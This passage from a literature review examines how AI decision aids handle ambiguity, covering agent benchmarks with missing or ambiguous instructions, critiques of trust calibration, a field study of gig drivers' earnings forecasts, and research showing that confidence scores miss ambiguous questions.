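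The zero for missing constraints is weak evidence of the agents' judgment. They had no way to know, for example, that a certain file was off limits, yet they were still scored on whether they followed the rule. This problem also differs from uncertainty as the organisation theorists describe it, because the agents did not know they were missing information.

The ambiguous-context tasks are the most similar to working from conflicting documents. In one, the agent has to write a sales report. The complete instructions name the authoritative source of data, while the ambiguous version mentions only the "available sources". Across all the ambiguous-context tasks, agents processed 69 per cent more text than they did with complete instructions, and their success rate fell by almost two-thirds. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents spent the extra effort finding and comparing sources. If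 so, they made the designer's error of collecting more data when they could not learn from it which source the user trusted. The five-minute limit on each run may have lowered the success rate further, since an agent could run out of time while searching.

When Su and Cardie supplied relevant Wikipedia passages, the models answered more questions correctly but asked for clarification even less often. For example, passages about the 1982 film make "Who played Annie?" easier to answer, but they don't show which film the user meant.

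### Trust when there is no known right answer

Most research on AI decision aids is about trust calibration, or whether people trust the aids to the right degree. A well-calibrated user follows the aid when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Benk and Sokol argue that this makes sense only for what Savage called small worlds. Someone has to know the right answer to judge whether the user should have followed the advice. The standard for that judgment has to stay the same, although talking to an AI may change what the user wants. The options, goals and possible results also have to be settled in advance.

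In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in a trail as a thunderstorm approaches. An AI aid recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker follows the advice, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. By the usual measure, the hiker relied on the AI appropriately because its advice was correct.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which an AI could help. The first is choosing among the options, here left or right. The second is choosing a way of deciding, such as waiting for the fog to clear, asking an experienced hiker or delegating the choice to the AI. The third is working out the goals, options and criteria, for instance whether shelter matters more than speed. Trust calibration deals with only one part of the second level, whether to delegate to the AI, but researchers have extended it to medicine, policing and investment.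 Benk and Sokol cite *More Is Not Better*, a 2026 study by Ojewale and colleagues of visual uncertainty cues, as a recent extension to language models that give personal, legal, medical and scientific advice.

One reply is that trust calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues, whom Benk and Sokol discuss, use statistical decision theory to define good reliance. They assume the value of each outcome is known, calculate how a rational Bayesian would use the aid, and compare real users with that benchmark. Hullman and colleagues go further and suggest that studies without such a framework can describe how people behave but cannot rigorously show that they decided badly. Benk and Sokol answer that researchers can calculate the benchmark only after someone has defined the problem, which is often the hard part.

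The hiking example supports their third level better than their case against decision theory. A hiker could list and weigh shelter, rain and the risk of slipping, so a Bayesian would say the aid had maximised the wrong quantity. The injury may also have been bad luck after a reasonable choice. Their argument is stronger for a case like Kai, where the managers have to decide what counts as success before anyone can say which advice was correct. But they offer no tested way to measure whether an aid helped people frame a problem, and they concede that judging the process instead of the outcome is difficult.

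### Earnings forecasts for gig drivers

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied displays of uncertainty outside the laboratory. They gave 51 American drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. Drivers saw one of four displays: a plain baseline, more detailed estimates, ranges, or ranges with hedging text.

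Before using the tool, drivers who saw plain ranges trusted it more than those who saw the baseline (4.2 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Hedging text seemed to cancel this advantage, as drivers who saw hedged ranges averaged 3.4. Over the following week, drivers who saw detailed estimates or hedged ranges relied on the tool significantly more than the baseline group, even though they reported the lowest trust. Dropping out counted as a loss of reliance, and only 33 drivers finished the week. The differences are tentative because each display had only about a dozen drivers, but they suggest that researchers cannot treat trust and reliance as the same thing.

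The interviews with seven of the drivers reveal more about ambiguity. Two thought the estimates left out bonuses and tips, when they included both. Another delivered by bicycle and felt that the tool did not account for it. Two of those who saw ranges could not imagine anyone earning as little as the lower figure. From a range of, say, $15 to $25 an hour, a driver can learn how much earnings vary, but not whether the figures include tips or apply to someone on a bicycle.

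In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson compared three ways of discouraging people from relying too much on a language model. The methods generally made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Highlighting the model's uncertainty had the smallest effect on reliance and made users think worse of the system. A disclaimer helped people rely on advice more appropriately, but only on questions from the American law school admission test, which have known right answers.

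### Whether a confidence score can show ambiguity

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests whether a low confidence score can warn users that a question is ambiguous. It uses 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several acceptable answers. The third leaves out so much that nobody could answer it without asking what it refers to. The researchers applied 16 uncertainty measures to GPT-4.1 and four older open models.

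The measures gave higher uncertainty when a question had several acceptable answers than when it was ambiguous and the model should have asked for clarification. A user who relied on the scores would therefore be reassured in the wrong cases. One common measure is how consistently a model answers when given the same question several times. If a model always interprets "Annie" as the 1982 film, its answers will agree perfectly, even though the question could refer to either of the other two films.

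All 16 measures also became worse at separating good responses from bad ones when the researchers mixed ambiguous questions with clear ones. The measure based on the model's stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.42, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Newer models might do better, but even an accurate score of 60 per cent could mean either that the model has poor information about the right film or that it has good information about three films. In the first case the user should look the answer up, and in the second she should say which film she means.

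More detailed displays might help users see which parts of an answer to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes methods that highlight the particular words a model is uncertain about, or measure uncertainty separately for each step of its reasoning. These methods can help only if the model is uncertain in the right place, and a model that answers 1982 may show no uncertainty about it.

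*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) divides uncertainty by its cause and studies whether users respond differently to randomness in the data and to gaps in what the model has learned. Neither category covers doubt about what the user meant, so a display that reported both accurately would still not show that the user could have meant any of the three Annies.

Links to sources do not fill that gap either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. For Annie, a citation could be sound but concern the wrong film. A display could instead list the three films with the actress in each and let the user choose the one they meant. This is the same design as the dairy display that gave a conclusion for each unit, and it works only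 if the model first finds the other readings.
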